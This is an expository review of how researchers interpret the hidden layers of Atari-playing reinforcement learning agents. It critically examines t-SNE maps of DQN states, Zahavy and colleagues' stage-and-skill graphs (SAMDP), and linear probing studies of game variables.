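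I don't think this settles the matter in favour of the second reading, because a failure on a rare screen is weak evidence about what the network has learned for common ones. Marcus makes a different objection, that the system has no idea what a tunnel or a wall is and has learned only "specific contingencies for particular scenarios". His main evidence is that A3C agents failed when researchers made small changes to the game. That objection is about how far the learning generalises. An agent could search many moves ahead and still fail in a changed game if its model of the game were wrong, and an agent with no search could cope well if its values held up on unfamiliar screens.

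High scores don't show that an agent searches ahead either. MuZero searches and reaches 864, but R2D2 also reaches 864 in some test conditions, and it simply picks the action with the highest learned value, as DQN does. Clearing both walls of Breakout evidently doesn't require search, so even a well-dug tunnel is poor evidence of it.

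## What do the t-SNE maps of hidden states show?

The last hidden layer of a DQN reduces each stack of pictures to 512 numbers, called activations. If two screens that look quite different produced nearly the same activations, that would suggest that the network had learned to ignore the difference. Mnih and colleagues looked for such cases in their 2015 paper using t-SNE, a method that places high-dimensional points on a flat map and tries to keep near neighbours together.

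### How t-SNE draws a map

In *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, van der Maaten and Hinton (2008) begin by turning distances into probabilities. For each point i, the method centres a bell curve on that point and gives every other point j a probability that falls with distance:

p<sub>j|i</sub> = exp(−‖x<sub>i</sub> − x<sub>j</sub>‖² / 2σ<sub>i</sub>²) / Σ<sub>k≠i</sub> exp(−‖x<sub>i</sub> − x<sub>k</sub>‖² / 2σ<sub>i</sub>²)

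Here x<sub>i</sub> is the hidden vector for state i and σ<sub>i</sub> is the width of its curve. The numerator is 0.61 at a distance of σ<sub>i</sub> and 0.01 at 3σ<sub>i</sub>, so nearly all the probability goes to close neighbours.

The user chooses a perplexity, and the program adjusts the width of each point's curve until 2<sup>H</sup> equals it, where H is the entropy of that point's probabilities in bits. Thirty equally likely neighbours have a perplexity of 30, so the setting is roughly the effective number of neighbours per point. Typical values are 5 to 50. Points in dense regions get narrower curves than isolated points.

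The program then combines the two directions into p<sub>ij</sub> = (p<sub>j|i</sub> + p<sub>i|j</sub>) / 2n, where n is the number of points, and scatters n points at random near the centre of a plane. From their positions y on the plane it computes a second set of probabilities:

q<sub>ij</sub> = (1 + ‖y<sub>i</sub> − y<sub>j</sub>‖²)<sup>−1</sup> / Σ<sub>k≠l</sub> (1 + ‖y<sub>k</sub> − y<sub>l</sub>‖²)<sup>−1</sup>

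t-SNE measures similarity on the map with a heavy-tailed distribution, which falls off much more slowly than a bell curve. It does this because a plane has too little room to place all the moderately distant points at the right distance. Doubling the radius of a ten-dimensional ball multiplies its volume by 1,024, but doubling the radius of a circle multiplies its area by only four. With the bell curve exp(−d²), similarity falls to 1% of its peak at a distance of about 2.1, compared with about 10 for the heavy-tailed curve. Moderately different points can therefore sit far apart on the map, which leaves gaps between groups.

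Finally, the program moves the points step by step to reduce the mismatch between the two sets of probabilities, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ p<sub>ij</sub> log(p<sub>ij</sub> / q<sub>ij</sub>)

Two points attract each other when p is larger than q and repel when p is smaller. Separating true neighbours adds more to the sum than placing two unrelated points side by side. Neighbours on the map are therefore usually, but not always, neighbours in the original space. The result can change from run to run because the sum has many local minima and the starting positions are random.

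### Two hours of Space Invaders

In Space Invaders, the player moves a cannon along the bottom of the screen, shelters behind orange bunkers and shoots at rows of descending enemy ships. Mnih and colleagues let a trained DQN play for two hours of game time, recorded the last hidden layer's activations for every state and ran t-SNE on them. At 15 decisions a second, two hours of play gives about 108,000 points. They coloured each point by the state value the network predicted and showed the screenshots for a few of them.

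The original form of t-SNE compares every pair of points, so it becomes impractical above about 10,000 points. *Visualizing Dynamics* (2016) mapped 120,000 states each from Breakout and Pacman by first reducing the 512 activations to the 50 directions in which they varied most, then using a faster approximation of t-SNE. This is sensible, but the directions with the most variation are not necessarily the ones that the Q-values depend on.

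On the Space Invaders map, full screens of enemies and nearly cleared screens had high values, while partly cleared ones had lower values. Mnih and colleagues attributed this to the network having learned that clearing a screen brings a new wave of enemies. A nearly empty screen offers few targets, so its high value does seem to include rewards from the next wave. With a discount of 0.99 per step, rewards three seconds (45 steps) away still count for about 64% of their full value. But the network could learn these high values without predicting a new screen, because screens with few enemies were soon followed by many rewards during training.

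This result also doesn't depend on t-SNE. A plot of predicted value against the number of enemies left would show it more clearly and would cover every state instead of a few screenshots.

On the map, screens that look alike were mostly close together, as the researchers expected. Some screens that look less alike were also close together and had similar values. Their explanation is that the bunkers matter little near the end of a level, so the network gives similar vectors to screens whose bunkers differ.

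### What the output layer guarantees

Part of this finding follows from the network's design. Write h(s) for the hidden vector of state s. The output layer computes

Q(s, a) = w<sub>a</sub> · h(s) + b<sub>a</sub>

with a weight vector w<sub>a</sub> and a constant b<sub>a</sub> for each action. The constants cancel when we compare two states, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

|Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)| = |w<sub>a</sub> · (h(s) − h(s′))| ≤ ‖w<sub>a</sub>‖ · ‖h(s) − h(s′)‖

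Let L be the length of the longest weight vector. If a* is the best action in s, then V(s) = Q(s, a*) ≤ Q(s′, a*) + L‖h(s) − h(s′)‖ ≤ V(s′) + L‖h(s) − h(s′)‖. The same argument works with the states swapped, so

|V(s) − V(s′)| ≤ L · ‖h(s) − h(s′)‖

In any network with a linear output, trained or not, the values of two states can differ by at most L times the distance between their hidden vectors, where L is a constant set by the output weights. If L is 0.5 and the vectors are 2 apart, the values can differ by at most 1. States with nearly identical vectors therefore have nearly identical values. Since t-SNE mostly keeps neighbours together, the colours should change smoothly across the map even if the network has learned nothing useful.

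Screens with similar Q-values don't necessarily have similar hidden vectors. Suppose there are only two hidden units, both with an output weight of 5. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have no active unit in common, but both give a value of 5. In the real network, too, vectors can differ in hundreds of directions without changing any Q-value, so two screens with equal values could easily have landed far apart on the map.

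Two points that are close in the hidden layer, not just on the map, necessarily have similar values. The interesting part of the finding is that some screens that look different to a person are close together. But the evidence for this is a few screenshots, and the screens may differ less as input to the network. Much of a Space Invaders screen is black background, so two screens with different bunkers may still be similar as 84×84 grey images.

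The bunker explanation is also a guess about cause. The network might ignore bunkers throughout the level, or it might still encode them but in a way that barely changes the distance between hidden vectors. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers could remove the bunkers from the same screens, early and late in a level, and measure how far the hidden vector moves.

There is some evidence that DQNs don't always place states with similar futures close together. In *Learning low-dimensional state embeddings and metastable clusters from time series data*, Sun, Gong and colleagues (2019) recorded the last hidden layer of a DQN during an Atari game and built new coordinates from the order in which the vectors appeared. Two states are close in these coordinates if the probabilities of what comes next are similar. States that were close in this sense shared similar future moves, even when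 their original hidden vectors were far apart. The sequence of vectors evidently contained some information about the future that the plain distances used by t-SNE did not reveal.

Euclidean distance also gives every direction in the hidden layer the same weight, including directions that have no effect on the Q-values. A map can therefore separate two groups of screens because of a difference that doesn't affect how the agent plays.

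### Strands, clusters and distances

Maps of this kind often contain long strands of points that follow a stretch of play. These strands do not by themselves show that the agent has learned routes, because consecutive inputs share three of their four frames and the fourth usually changes little, so their hidden vectors will normally be close. At a perplexity of 30, a state's whole neighbourhood could consist of the 15 decisions before it and the 15 after it, which span two seconds of play.

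Van der Maaten and Hinton's experiments show that t-SNE can arrange images in ordered curves without a neural network. They used 1,440 photographs of 20 objects, each in 72 rotated positions, reduced the raw pixels to 30 dimensions and ran t-SNE. Many of the objects appeared as closed loops, with the views in order of rotation. A game filmed 15 times a second should give strands for much the same reason, since successive frames usually look alike.

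The larger layout is even harder to interpret. In the standard critique, *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016) ran t-SNE on two artificial clusters, one ten times as spread out as the other, and both came out about the same size. This happens because t-SNE fits a separate neighborhood width to each point, which stretches dense regions and shrinks sparse ones. So a big cluster on the Space Invaders map does not mean that the network distinguishes many situations there.

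They also made three clusters of 50 points, with one pair five times as far apart as another. At a perplexity of 50 the map showed the distances fairly well, but at lower perplexities the clusters looked equally spaced. With 200 points in each cluster, no perplexity they tried showed the distances well. The Space Invaders map has about 108,000 points, so a perplexity in the usual range would cover a tiny fraction of them. Full screens and nearly cleared screens lie in different parts of the map, but the gap between them is weak evidence of how differently the network encodes them.

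t-SNE can show clusters that don't exist in the data. Wattenberg and colleagues drew 500 points at random from a single bell-shaped cloud in 100 dimensions, and t-SNE with a perplexity of 2 arranged them into what looked like distinct clumps.

The maps still have some value despite these problems. Perplexity 2 is well below the recommended range, and van der Maaten and Hinton had found that the quality of their maps varied little from run to run. Researchers have also proved that t-SNE, with suitable settings, separates groups that are clearly separate in the original data. It preserves neighbours well, too. When each of 6,000 handwritten digits was given the label of its nearest neighbour, 5.13% of the labels were wrong using a two-dimensional map and 5.75% using the original 784 pixels. This supports comparing neighbouring screens, which is the part of the Space Invaders analysis that depends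 on t-SNE. It gives much less support for naming regions of the map, as later researchers did when they divided games into stages and skills.

### Human play on the same map

Mnih and colleagues made a second map by taking screens from two hours of the agent's play and 30 minutes of human play, and running t-SNE on the network's hidden vectors for all of them together. Human and agent points formed similar structures with overlapping clusters. The researchers concluded that DQN's representations "do indeed generalize to data generated from policies other than its own", and that the agent goes through sequences of states similar to those in human play.

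The second conclusion is reasonable, but the overlap could come from the game as much as from the agent. Every game of Space Invaders starts with the same screen, and any player who survives clears the enemies in waves, so two competent players will see many of the same screens. The network will give those screens the same vectors each time. A map made from raw pixels would probably show overlap too.

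Overlap is weak evidence for the first conclusion because it doesn't show whether the network's predictions about the human's screens were right. It could even be a bad sign, if the network gave the same vector to two situations that call for different moves. A better test would let the agent take over from the human at many points and compare its predicted values with the rewards it then collected.

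*Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2018) tested an agent from positions in human games of Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man. The agent combined Double DQN with two other improvements to DQN. Four people played 30 games each, and the agent took over from positions along 75 of the longer recordings. It consistently overestimated the values of states it would not have reached on its own, whereas its errors in its own games were small and centred on zero. An agent that had begun its training games with 50 random moves scored nearly twice as much from the human positions.

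A study of Amidar agents also used the last hidden layer, but measured distances in it directly instead of drawing a map. The further a test state was from the training states, the worse the agent tended to do, which is some evidence that hidden distances reflect how familiar a state is to the network. This suggests that the human's screens that overlapped with the agent's on the Space Invaders map were probably familiar to the network, so the overlap doesn't show how it handles unfamiliar ones. Unfamiliar screens may be less of a problem in Space Invaders than in Amidar because its screens vary less between players, but nobody seems to have made the same measurement in Space Invaders.

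### Maps without a trained network

One control for the Space Invaders map is a second map of the same screens made from raw pixels. If the screens with different bunkers are neighbours there too, the network didn't bring them together. Another is a map from an untrained network with the same architecture, which would separate the effect of training from that of the layers themselves. A third is the original map coloured by the rewards that followed each screen instead of by the network's predicted values. Those rewards aren't computed from the hidden vector, so the network's linear output layer can't make their colours smooth.

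None of these seems to have been published for Space Invaders, although the first two need little more than the recorded screens. There are some close relatives:

- Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2018), in *An Atari Model Zoo*, made a map of Seaquest from the console's 1,024 bits of memory, with no network involved. A2C and an evolutionary method covered similar parts of it, and Ape-X, a fast variant of DQN, covered a distinct part. A map can therefore show clear differences in how agents play without any information about what they represent.
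- *Policy Distillation* (2015) trained one network to imitate DQN agents on ten games and mapped two of its layers. The games were already distinct in the first layer, which may simply reflect how different their screens look.
- *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (2022) compared maps of a maze made from the features of many learning methods, including random ones. Random features gave a near-circle, while several methods gave a recognisable picture of the maze. But two of the methods with good pictures performed poorly, and one that performed well had a map that nobody could interpret.

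The closest comparison with an untrained network on Atari is numerical and doesn't use a map. In *Investigating the Properties of Neural Network Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Miahi and colleagues (2022) studied Rainbow, a version of DQN with several improvements. They used the output of its convolutional layers, which comes before the layer that Mnih and colleagues mapped. For pairs of states, they divided the difference in value by the distance between the two vectors, the ratio that L limits in the bound above. In Space Invaders, the average ratio was about 30 times as high for random features as for trained ones (6.908 against 0.228). In Breakout, it was 6.034 against 0.229.

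Training therefore seems to arrange states so that value changes gradually from one to the next, which does not follow from the linear-output argument alone. The factor of 30 may overstate this effect, since the ratio would also fall if training only made all the activations larger.

Wang and colleagues' other measure, which compares the distance between consecutive states with the distance between randomly chosen ones, does not have that problem. In Space Invaders and Breakout, the random features already kept consecutive states relatively close together, and training significantly weakened this pattern. An untrained network would therefore probably produce strands as well.

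They also tested whether the features were useful by freezing them, switching to a different version of the same game and letting the agent learn new values for 10 million frames. With the trained features, the agent generally learned better than one starting from scratch, while with the random features it could hardly learn at all.

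## Did the network divide games into stages and skills?

Zahavy and colleagues went further than DeepMind by naming the regions of their maps. In *Graying the black box*, they argued that a DQN divides a game into stages and learns a skill for each one, although nobody programmed either. The conference version attributed DQN's success to this ability. A longer version added that the network learns "an internal model" of the game.

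Zahavy and colleagues studied Breakout, Seaquest and Pacman. For each game they made a t-SNE map of the last hidden layer over 120,000 decisions, a little more than two hours of play, and coloured the points by hand-made features. For Breakout, these were the positions of the paddle and ball, the ball's direction, the number of missing bricks and whether there was a tunnel, meaning at least one clear column. Clicking a point showed its screenshot. A second, three-dimensional map had arrows from each state to the next.

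The researchers then identified clusters by eye and used the colours and screenshots to work out what they meant. If play entered and left a group of clusters at definite places, they called the group an option, or skill. Formally, a skill consists of the states in which it can start, a rule for choosing actions while it runs, and a probability of stopping in each state.

### The tunnel on the Breakout map

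In clusters 1 to 3 the agent is digging a tunnel on the left. In cluster 1 the ball is heading for the tunnel, in cluster 2 it is on the right of the screen, and in cluster 3 it is bouncing back off the bricks. Once play enters these clusters, it stays there until the tunnel is open. The predicted value rises as the column of bricks thins and peaks at the breakthrough. Play then moves to clusters 4 to 7, and on the three-dimensional map every path between the two groups runs through a single point.

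This is better evidence of regular tunnelling than DeepMind's video, because it comes from two hours of play. But play never leaving clusters 1 to 3 early is only weak evidence of skill. Bricks don't grow back, so every wall goes from closed to open once and stays open until the agent clears it. Any map that separates closed walls from open ones will show a single crossing, even if the player opened the gap by accident. To test whether the agent aims, one could count its hits on each column, or compare its moves with the tunnel open and closed for the same ball and paddle positions.

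Cluster 7 comes from a bug in the emulator that sometimes lets the ball through before the tunnel is complete. The network gives these states high values, as it does the other tunnel states. Zahavy and colleagues conclude that the representation reflects the game's dynamics as well as its pixels. The high values suggest that the network can identify a promising position without a finished tunnel. However, the pixels could also explain these values, since the ball is visibly above the wall and many rewards must have followed such screens in training. The separate cluster is even slight evidence against the conclusion, because a representation based only on what happens next would probably have grouped these states with the others in which the ball is above the wall.

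### Oxygen and divers in Seaquest

In Seaquest the player shoots enemies and picks up divers while the submarine's oxygen runs down. Shooting enemies earns points immediately, but divers earn points only when the submarine surfaces with six of them. Surfacing with one to five refills the oxygen without a bonus, and the player loses a life by surfacing with none.

The map divides mainly by oxygen level and by whether the agent has collected a diver. The diver division is probably the study's best evidence that training shaped the map. A collected diver takes up only a few pixels, far fewer than the moving enemies, so a map of raw screens would be unlikely to show this division.

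The game's rules also give a reason to expect this separation. Near the surface, moving up refills the oxygen if there is a diver on board and loses a life if there isn't, so the Q-value of "up" should differ greatly between the two cases. By the output-layer inequality, if two states differ by δ in any Q-value, their hidden vectors must be at least δ/L apart. With L = 0.5, a difference of 5 requires a distance of at least 10. A network that surfaces correctly therefore has to separate these states, at least near the surface.

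In Seaquest, the network's predicted values followed the oxygen level and the number of enemies, but did not rise when a diver was available or had been collected. The agent never visited the bottom third of the screen and never collected more than two divers, so it never received the bonus for collecting six.

The agent did have a refuelling routine. With a diver on board, it kept shooting until its oxygen was critically low, then rose to the surface and refilled. The routine could start from two regions of the map, depending on how much oxygen was left when the agent picked up the diver, but both led through the same small cluster just before refuelling. The routine was imperfect, since in another part of the map the agent surfaced while it still had oxygen to use. Without a diver, the agent rose as its oxygen ran low and kept shooting just below the surface. It had learned not to surface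 without a diver, but it hadn't learned to pick one up first.

This is the most skill-like behaviour in the study, because the agent behaves differently with and without a diver. The loop on the map is weaker evidence of a skill, since any player who refuels goes from low oxygen to the surface and back to high oxygen.

### A fixed route in Pacman

The Pacman maze has a bonus pellet in each corner that makes the ghosts harmless for a short time. The agent took these pellets in a fixed order: bottom left, top right, bottom right, top left. A histogram of collection times shows that it took them at very specific moments. The clusters follow this route, and the screens within each cluster have similar patterns of remaining pellets and similar agent positions. Another cluster shows the agent hiding from the ghosts in the top-left corner.

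Because rewards are clipped, a bonus pellet worth five points counts the same in training as an ordinary one worth one point. The agent's interest in the corners therefore probably comes from the safety that bonus pellets provide, or from the rewards that this safety makes possible. Clipping also explains why screens with a bonus box worth 100 points have low predicted values.

Zahavy and colleagues call this a "location-based policy". Visiting the same places in the same order at the same times looks more like a memorised route than a set of skills for dealing with ghosts. The clusters can't show which one the agent learned, because both would produce the same sequence of stages.

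### From a map to a graph

Finding clusters by hand is slow and subjective. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Discovers Internal Models*, Baram, Zahavy and Mannor (2016) concede that the earlier claim to have observed skills had no quantitative evidence. They address this with the Semi Aggregated Markov Decision Process (SAMDP), which the longer version of *Graying the black box* also uses. A Markov decision process describes a game by its states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. The SAMDP replaces the states with clusters and the single actions with skills that last many steps, which reduces two hours of play to a graph with 15 to 25 nodes.

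Zahavy and colleagues show why the choice of representation matters with a toy example in which an agent walks through a maze to a ball and then returns. If the graph's nodes are regions of the maze, the outward and return routes overlap and the graph is hard to read. The researchers separated the routes by mirroring the coordinates of every position visited after the agent reached the ball, which made the graph easy to read. They supplied this representation themselves, but they argue that a DQN learns such a representation on its own.

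For the Atari games, each state becomes a point with three coordinates: its two positions on the t-SNE map and the network's predicted value, all scaled to the same variance. The clustering method is a variant of K-means, which places K centres among the points, assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its points and repeats. The variant also takes account of a point's neighbours in time. It assigns the state at time t to the cluster i that minimises

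Σ<sub>j=t−w…t+w</sub> ‖x<sub>j</sub> − μ<sub>i</sub>‖²

where μ<sub>i</sub> is the centre of cluster i. With w = 7, the largest window tried, each assignment depends on 15 decisions, or one second of play.

A skill is then simply a move from one cluster to another. It starts when play enters cluster i and ends when play reaches cluster j. The recording gives each skill's average length k, its discounted reward r and the probability P<sub>ij</sub> that cluster j comes after cluster i. The researchers ignore visits shorter than two decisions and transitions with a probability below 0.1. The value of each cluster follows from

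v = (I − γ<sup>k</sup>P)<sup>−1</sup> r

Suppose two clusters always lead to each other, and each lasts 10 decisions and earns a reward of 1. Each is then worth 1/(1 − 0.99¹⁰) ≈ 10.5. The papers have a plus sign instead of the minus, which would give 0.53 and is presumably a misprint.

Four criteria decide which graph to keep:

- Value error is the relative difference between the graph's values and the network's average predictions in each cluster.
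- Inertia is the total squared distance of the points from their cluster centres.
- The intensity factor compares the number of transitions between clusters with the number inside them.
- Entropy is low when each cluster usually leads to the same next one.

Zahavy and colleagues tried 77 combinations of cluster count (15 to 25) and window size (1 to 7). They ranked the combinations on each of four criteria and chose the one whose worst rank was best.

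The researchers left out larger graphs as too cumbersome to analyse and smaller ones as too simple. The number of stages therefore depends partly on what size of graph suits a human reader. K-means would also find 20 clusters in data with no real groups if it were set to find 20.

The gaps on the map don't show whether the stages are distinct either. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) proved in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that data with almost no cluster structure can produce exactly the same map as strongly clustered data. Adding a constant C to every squared distance multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction for p<sub>j|i</sub> by exp(−C/2σ<sub>i</sub>²), so p<sub>j|i</sub> doesn't change. Suppose points are 1 apart within a cluster and 2 apart between clusters, so the squared distances are 1 and 4. Adding 96 makes them 97 and 100, and the distances become 9.85 and 10. The clusters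 nearly vanish, but t-SNE computes the same p<sub>j|i</sub> for both datasets.

This change leaves each point's nearest neighbours the same, so the map can correctly show which screens are alike while misrepresenting how sharply they divide. Zahavy and colleagues also tried clustering the activations without t-SNE, but preferred the map because it was fast and gave "nice results".

### What the tests of the graph measured

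The automatic graph for Breakout largely agreed with the clusters the researchers had found by hand. In *Visualizing Dynamics*, which used 20 clusters, cluster 10 had one main exit, and its average screenshot showed the agent carving the left tunnel. Clusters 6 and 16 had several exits and blurry average images. An algorithm with no Breakout-specific features found the tunnel again, which is some reassurance, but it worked from the same kind of map, so its result isn't independent evidence about the network.

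The researchers also noted that each cluster led to only a few others. But *Visualizing Dynamics* had chosen its graph for minimum entropy, which favours this pattern. In the later graphs, the cut-off at 0.1 limited each cluster to at most ten exits.

To check that the chosen graph was better than chance, Zahavy and colleagues built 10,000 graphs from randomly assigned clusters, and none beat it on any criterion. This test is very easy to pass, because with 20 random labels, play would change cluster at about 19 decisions in 20, while consecutive screens nearly always belong together. Even cutting the recording into 20 consecutive blocks of time would give an entropy of zero, because each block leads only to the next. It would be more useful to compare the graph with those produced by running the whole procedure on raw pixels or on an untrained network.

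The graph's values were close to the network's predictions, which the researchers took as evidence that the graph fits the data. This test is partly circular, because the predicted value is one of the three coordinates used for clustering and the value error helped to select the graph. It still provides some evidence, because the graph's values come from rewards the agent received. But if the network's predictions roughly match the rewards that follow, many ways of dividing up the game would pass the test. A good match is therefore stronger evidence that the predictions are accurate than that the game was divided correctly.

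The tests on held-out games give stronger evidence. Zahavy and colleagues used one part of the data to find the best transition from each cluster according to the graph. In the other part, transitions in the highest-scoring games matched these choices better than transitions in the lowest-scoring games did. So the clusters contain information about how well a game is going.

They then used this to build an "eject button". They estimated one set of transitions from good games and another from bad games, and stopped a new game as soon as its path looked more like the bad ones. These are the average scores over 60 test games, as Baram and colleagues report them:

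| Game | All games | Games not stopped | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Breakout | 293 | 400 | +36% |
| Seaquest | 5,641 | 6,780 | +20% |
| Pacman | 230 | 241 | +4.7% |

The agent plays no better with this rule, although Baram and colleagues describe the result as a performance gain. The rule raises the average score by leaving out games predicted to go badly. If it stopped half the Breakout games, for instance, the stopped games would have averaged 186. The table doesn't include the number of games stopped, and the rule isn't compared with a simpler one, such as stopping any game whose score is behind schedule. The result shows that the graph can sometimes give warning of a bad game, which would be useful where a person could take over.

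### Is the graph an internal model?

The claim that DQN learns an internal model draws on a principle from control theory, which the papers quote as "Every good key must be a model of the lock it opens". Baram and colleagues take this to mean that any system that solves a control task must contain a part that can predict the task's dynamics. The theorem they cite, by Eduardo Sontag, is about adaptation and regulation, such as holding a quantity steady against outside disturbances, and it isn't clear that it applies to Breakout. An agent with a large enough table of correct Q-values could play the game perfectly without predicting future screens.

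The researchers built the graph by counting transitions and adding up rewards in the recorded play, rather than finding it inside the network. The network supplied only the hidden vectors and values that define the clusters. The same procedure applied to the console's 128 bytes of memory would also produce stages, skills and transition probabilities, though the memory has learned nothing.

The transition probabilities also depend on both the game's rules and the agent's policy. They describe what follows the moves this agent makes, whereas a model of the game would also have to cover the moves it doesn't make. One way to look for such a model would be to train a simple predictor to estimate the next hidden vector from the current one and an action, then test it on actions the agent would not have chosen.

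The claim about skills has a similar weakness. The SAMDP defines every move between clusters as a skill, so by this definition a player who pressed buttons at random would have skills too. Baram and colleagues acknowledge that the graph shows little of what the agent does within a skill, and that the skills contain artefacts of the clustering method. They also don't claim that the graph is Markovian, so the next cluster may depend on more than the current one.

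A DQN has no memory, so it can't have a hierarchy in the usual sense, where an agent chooses a skill and keeps to it until it ends. The stages describe how a single rule behaves on different kinds of screen, and the screens change in stages as bricks, pellets and oxygen run out. Any representation good enough to play these games would probably show these stages.

The evidence supports the more modest conclusion that the agents behaved in regular, recognisable ways, and that the last hidden layer arranged screens so that neighbours tended to share features that matter for play, even one as small as a collected diver. The maps were also useful for finding faults. For example, the agent neglected the lower part of the sea, and the first screens of each game, which the program pads with blank frames, had their own small regions of the map and wrong predicted values.

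### Later attempts to extract stages

Few papers have continued this line of work on Atari. Saulières's survey, which covers papers up to 2024, lists only three that map a DQN's hidden states on these games, and two of those are from Zahavy's group.

The third builds clusters into the network. Annasamy and Sycara (2018), in *Towards Better Interpretability in Deep Q-Networks*, gave each action 20 learned vectors, called keys, each with a fixed value between −25 and 25. The network compares its hidden vector with an action's keys, turns the similarities into weights w<sub>i</sub> that add up to 1, and computes

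Q(s, a) = Σ w<sub>i</sub> v<sub>i</sub>

where v<sub>i</sub> is the value attached to key i. On a t-SNE map, the hidden vectors gathered neatly around the keys. Those of an ordinary Double DQN were "not easily separable". This doesn't contradict Zahavy and colleagues directly, because the games were different and the clusters here stand for actions and values instead of stages. But it does suggest that clear clusters are not something every value network produces.

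Annasamy and Sycara also trained their network to reconstruct the screen from its hidden vector, so that they could turn each key into a picture. In Ms. Pac-Man the pictures showed yellow blobs in many places, which they took to be memorised positions of the player's character. Choosing actions by comparing the screen with these pictures matched the agent's own choice at most 31% of the time, against about 11% for random choice among nine actions, so the pictures capture some of what determines the agent's choices, but far from all of it. When they placed an extra pellet beside a route from training, the agent ignored it and repeated its old moves, which is consistent with having memorised the route.

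Other methods build graphs without looking at hidden layers. Topin and Veloso (2019), in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, use a learned value function and a set of observed transitions to group states into abstract ones, and connect these in a graph called an Abstracted Policy Graph. A user can explain a single decision by where it is likely to lead. The method doesn't depend on how the value function was produced, so its graphs describe what an agent does and aren't evidence that the network represents the same stages. Saulières describes a related approach by Bewley and Lawry, which groups states by the agent's action, its value estimates and how the states change over time.

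A recurrent network, which carries information from one decision to the next, could in principle keep track of a stage that the screen doesn't show. Koul and colleagues compressed the memory of recurrent policy networks, which were not DQNs, into a small number of discrete states and extracted a finite-state machine, a diagram of those states and the moves between them. According to *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019), these diagrams can reveal features such as cycles in a policy, but the individual states are hard to interpret.

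## What information do the hidden layers hold?

Zahavy and colleagues had to judge by eye what the screens in each cluster had in common. A linear probe replaces that judgement with a measurement. A researcher runs a trained network on many screens and records one layer's activations along with a known fact about each screen, such as the ball's position. The researcher then fits a linear formula that predicts the fact from the activations, without changing the network's weights. If the formula also works on new screens, the layer holds the information in a form that a linear formula can extract.

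### Present but not used

A hidden layer can contain the ball's position even if the agent doesn't use it to choose actions. Suppose a layer has two units, with activations (1, 3) when the ball is in column 10, (2, 2) when it is in column 20 and (3, 1) when it is in column 30. A probe that multiplies the first unit by ten gives the column exactly. Now suppose the Q-value of "left" is 0.5 times the sum of the two units, and the Q-value of "right" is 0.6 times the sum. The sum is always 4, so the Q-values are always 2 and 2.4, and the agent moves right wherever the ball is.

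A probe can also succeed by using something correlated with its target. In Pong the opponent's paddle follows the ball, so a probe for the ball's height could do quite well by using the opponent's position instead. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) describes Pong agents that also have a brittle reliance on the opponent's position, and finds the same flaw in a tiny PPO policy that receives the positions as numbers instead of pixels.

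### Probes on 22 games

*Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari* (Anand, Racah and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known probing study on Atari. The researchers took the facts about each screen from the console's 128 bytes of memory, using the games' commented source code to find out what each byte stores. This gave them 308 variables across 22 games. Breakout has 35: one for the paddle, two for the ball, one for the score and 31 others, mostly for the bricks.

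A byte has 256 possible values, so each probe was a linear classifier that chose one of 256 answers. The researchers dropped variables that hardly changed, then fitted the probes on 35,000 frames and tested them on 10,000 others. They scored the probes with F1, which has a maximum of 1 and combines how often a probe is right when it predicts a value with the share of that value's true occurrences it finds.

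None of the probed networks was a DQN, though all used the 2013 DQN's convolutional design, enlarged for full-size screens. One had random weights. Several were trained without any reward, including one trained with the researchers' own method, ST-DIM, which teaches a network to recognise which parts of two frames belong to consecutive moments. Another was trained directly on the memory labels to give a rough upper limit for the others. The only game-playing agents in the comparison were PPO agents.

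These are F1 scores on frames from the PPO agents' play. The "commonest value" column is for a baseline that always gives the most frequent answer:

| Game | Commonest value | Untrained | PPO | ST-DIM | Trained on labels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Breakout | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| Pong | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Seaquest | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.07 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
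| Tennis | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Mean of 22 games | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.62 | 0.78 |

The PPO features did worse than those of an untrained network in 20 of the 22 games. Anand and colleagues call this a first attempt that needs checking with other policies and models, but it is a reason not to read too much into high or low probe scores.

The oddest result is in Pong, where the PPO agent averaged 21 points, the maximum, so it must have responded to the ball, yet the probes could barely read anything from its features. One likely reason is that the classifier treats an answer one pixel off as completely wrong, while a player only needs to know roughly where the ball is relative to the paddle, so training gives the network no reason to keep the exact positions of both. An agent can therefore score low on this test and still make excellent use of the information it needs to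 play.

In Montezuma's Revenge the agent scored nothing, so it had no reward to learn from, and training seems to have destroyed most of what the random weights preserved. The high score for random weights isn't evidence of much either, because a random convolutional layer still passes on a scrambled version of the picture. Large or stationary things such as the score display survive scrambling quite well, but small objects do not. Across all the games, the untrained network scored 0.13 on balls and missiles, barely above the 0.10 from always guessing the most common value.

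A higher probe score does not make features more useful, since agents could hardly learn from random features in the transfer test by Wang and colleagues.

### Shifting the activations

To test whether a network uses the information a probe reads, a researcher can shift the activations along the probe's direction and see whether the output changes. In the two-unit example, moving from (1, 3) to (2, 3) raises both Q-values, but moving to (2, 2), where the activations go when the ball moves, leaves them unchanged. The result therefore depends on the direction of the shift, and a shift that never occurs in play can change the output in ways that play never would.

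*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) combined the two steps on Breakout and Pong, using world models, which, unlike a DQN, learn to predict the next screen. Zhang scored the probes by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse. In one of the models, IRIS, a linear probe read the ball's horizontal position in Breakout with an R² of 0.85, compared with −1.21 for a random network and −1.31 for raw pixels. It read the paddle's position with an R² of 0.9994, but raw pixels gave 0.9989, so that result shows almost nothing about the model.

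A linear probe can miss information that a layer holds in nonlinear form. In one of the later layers of the other model, DIAMOND, the linear probe for the ball scored −0.27, while a small neural network trained on the same activations scored 0.91.

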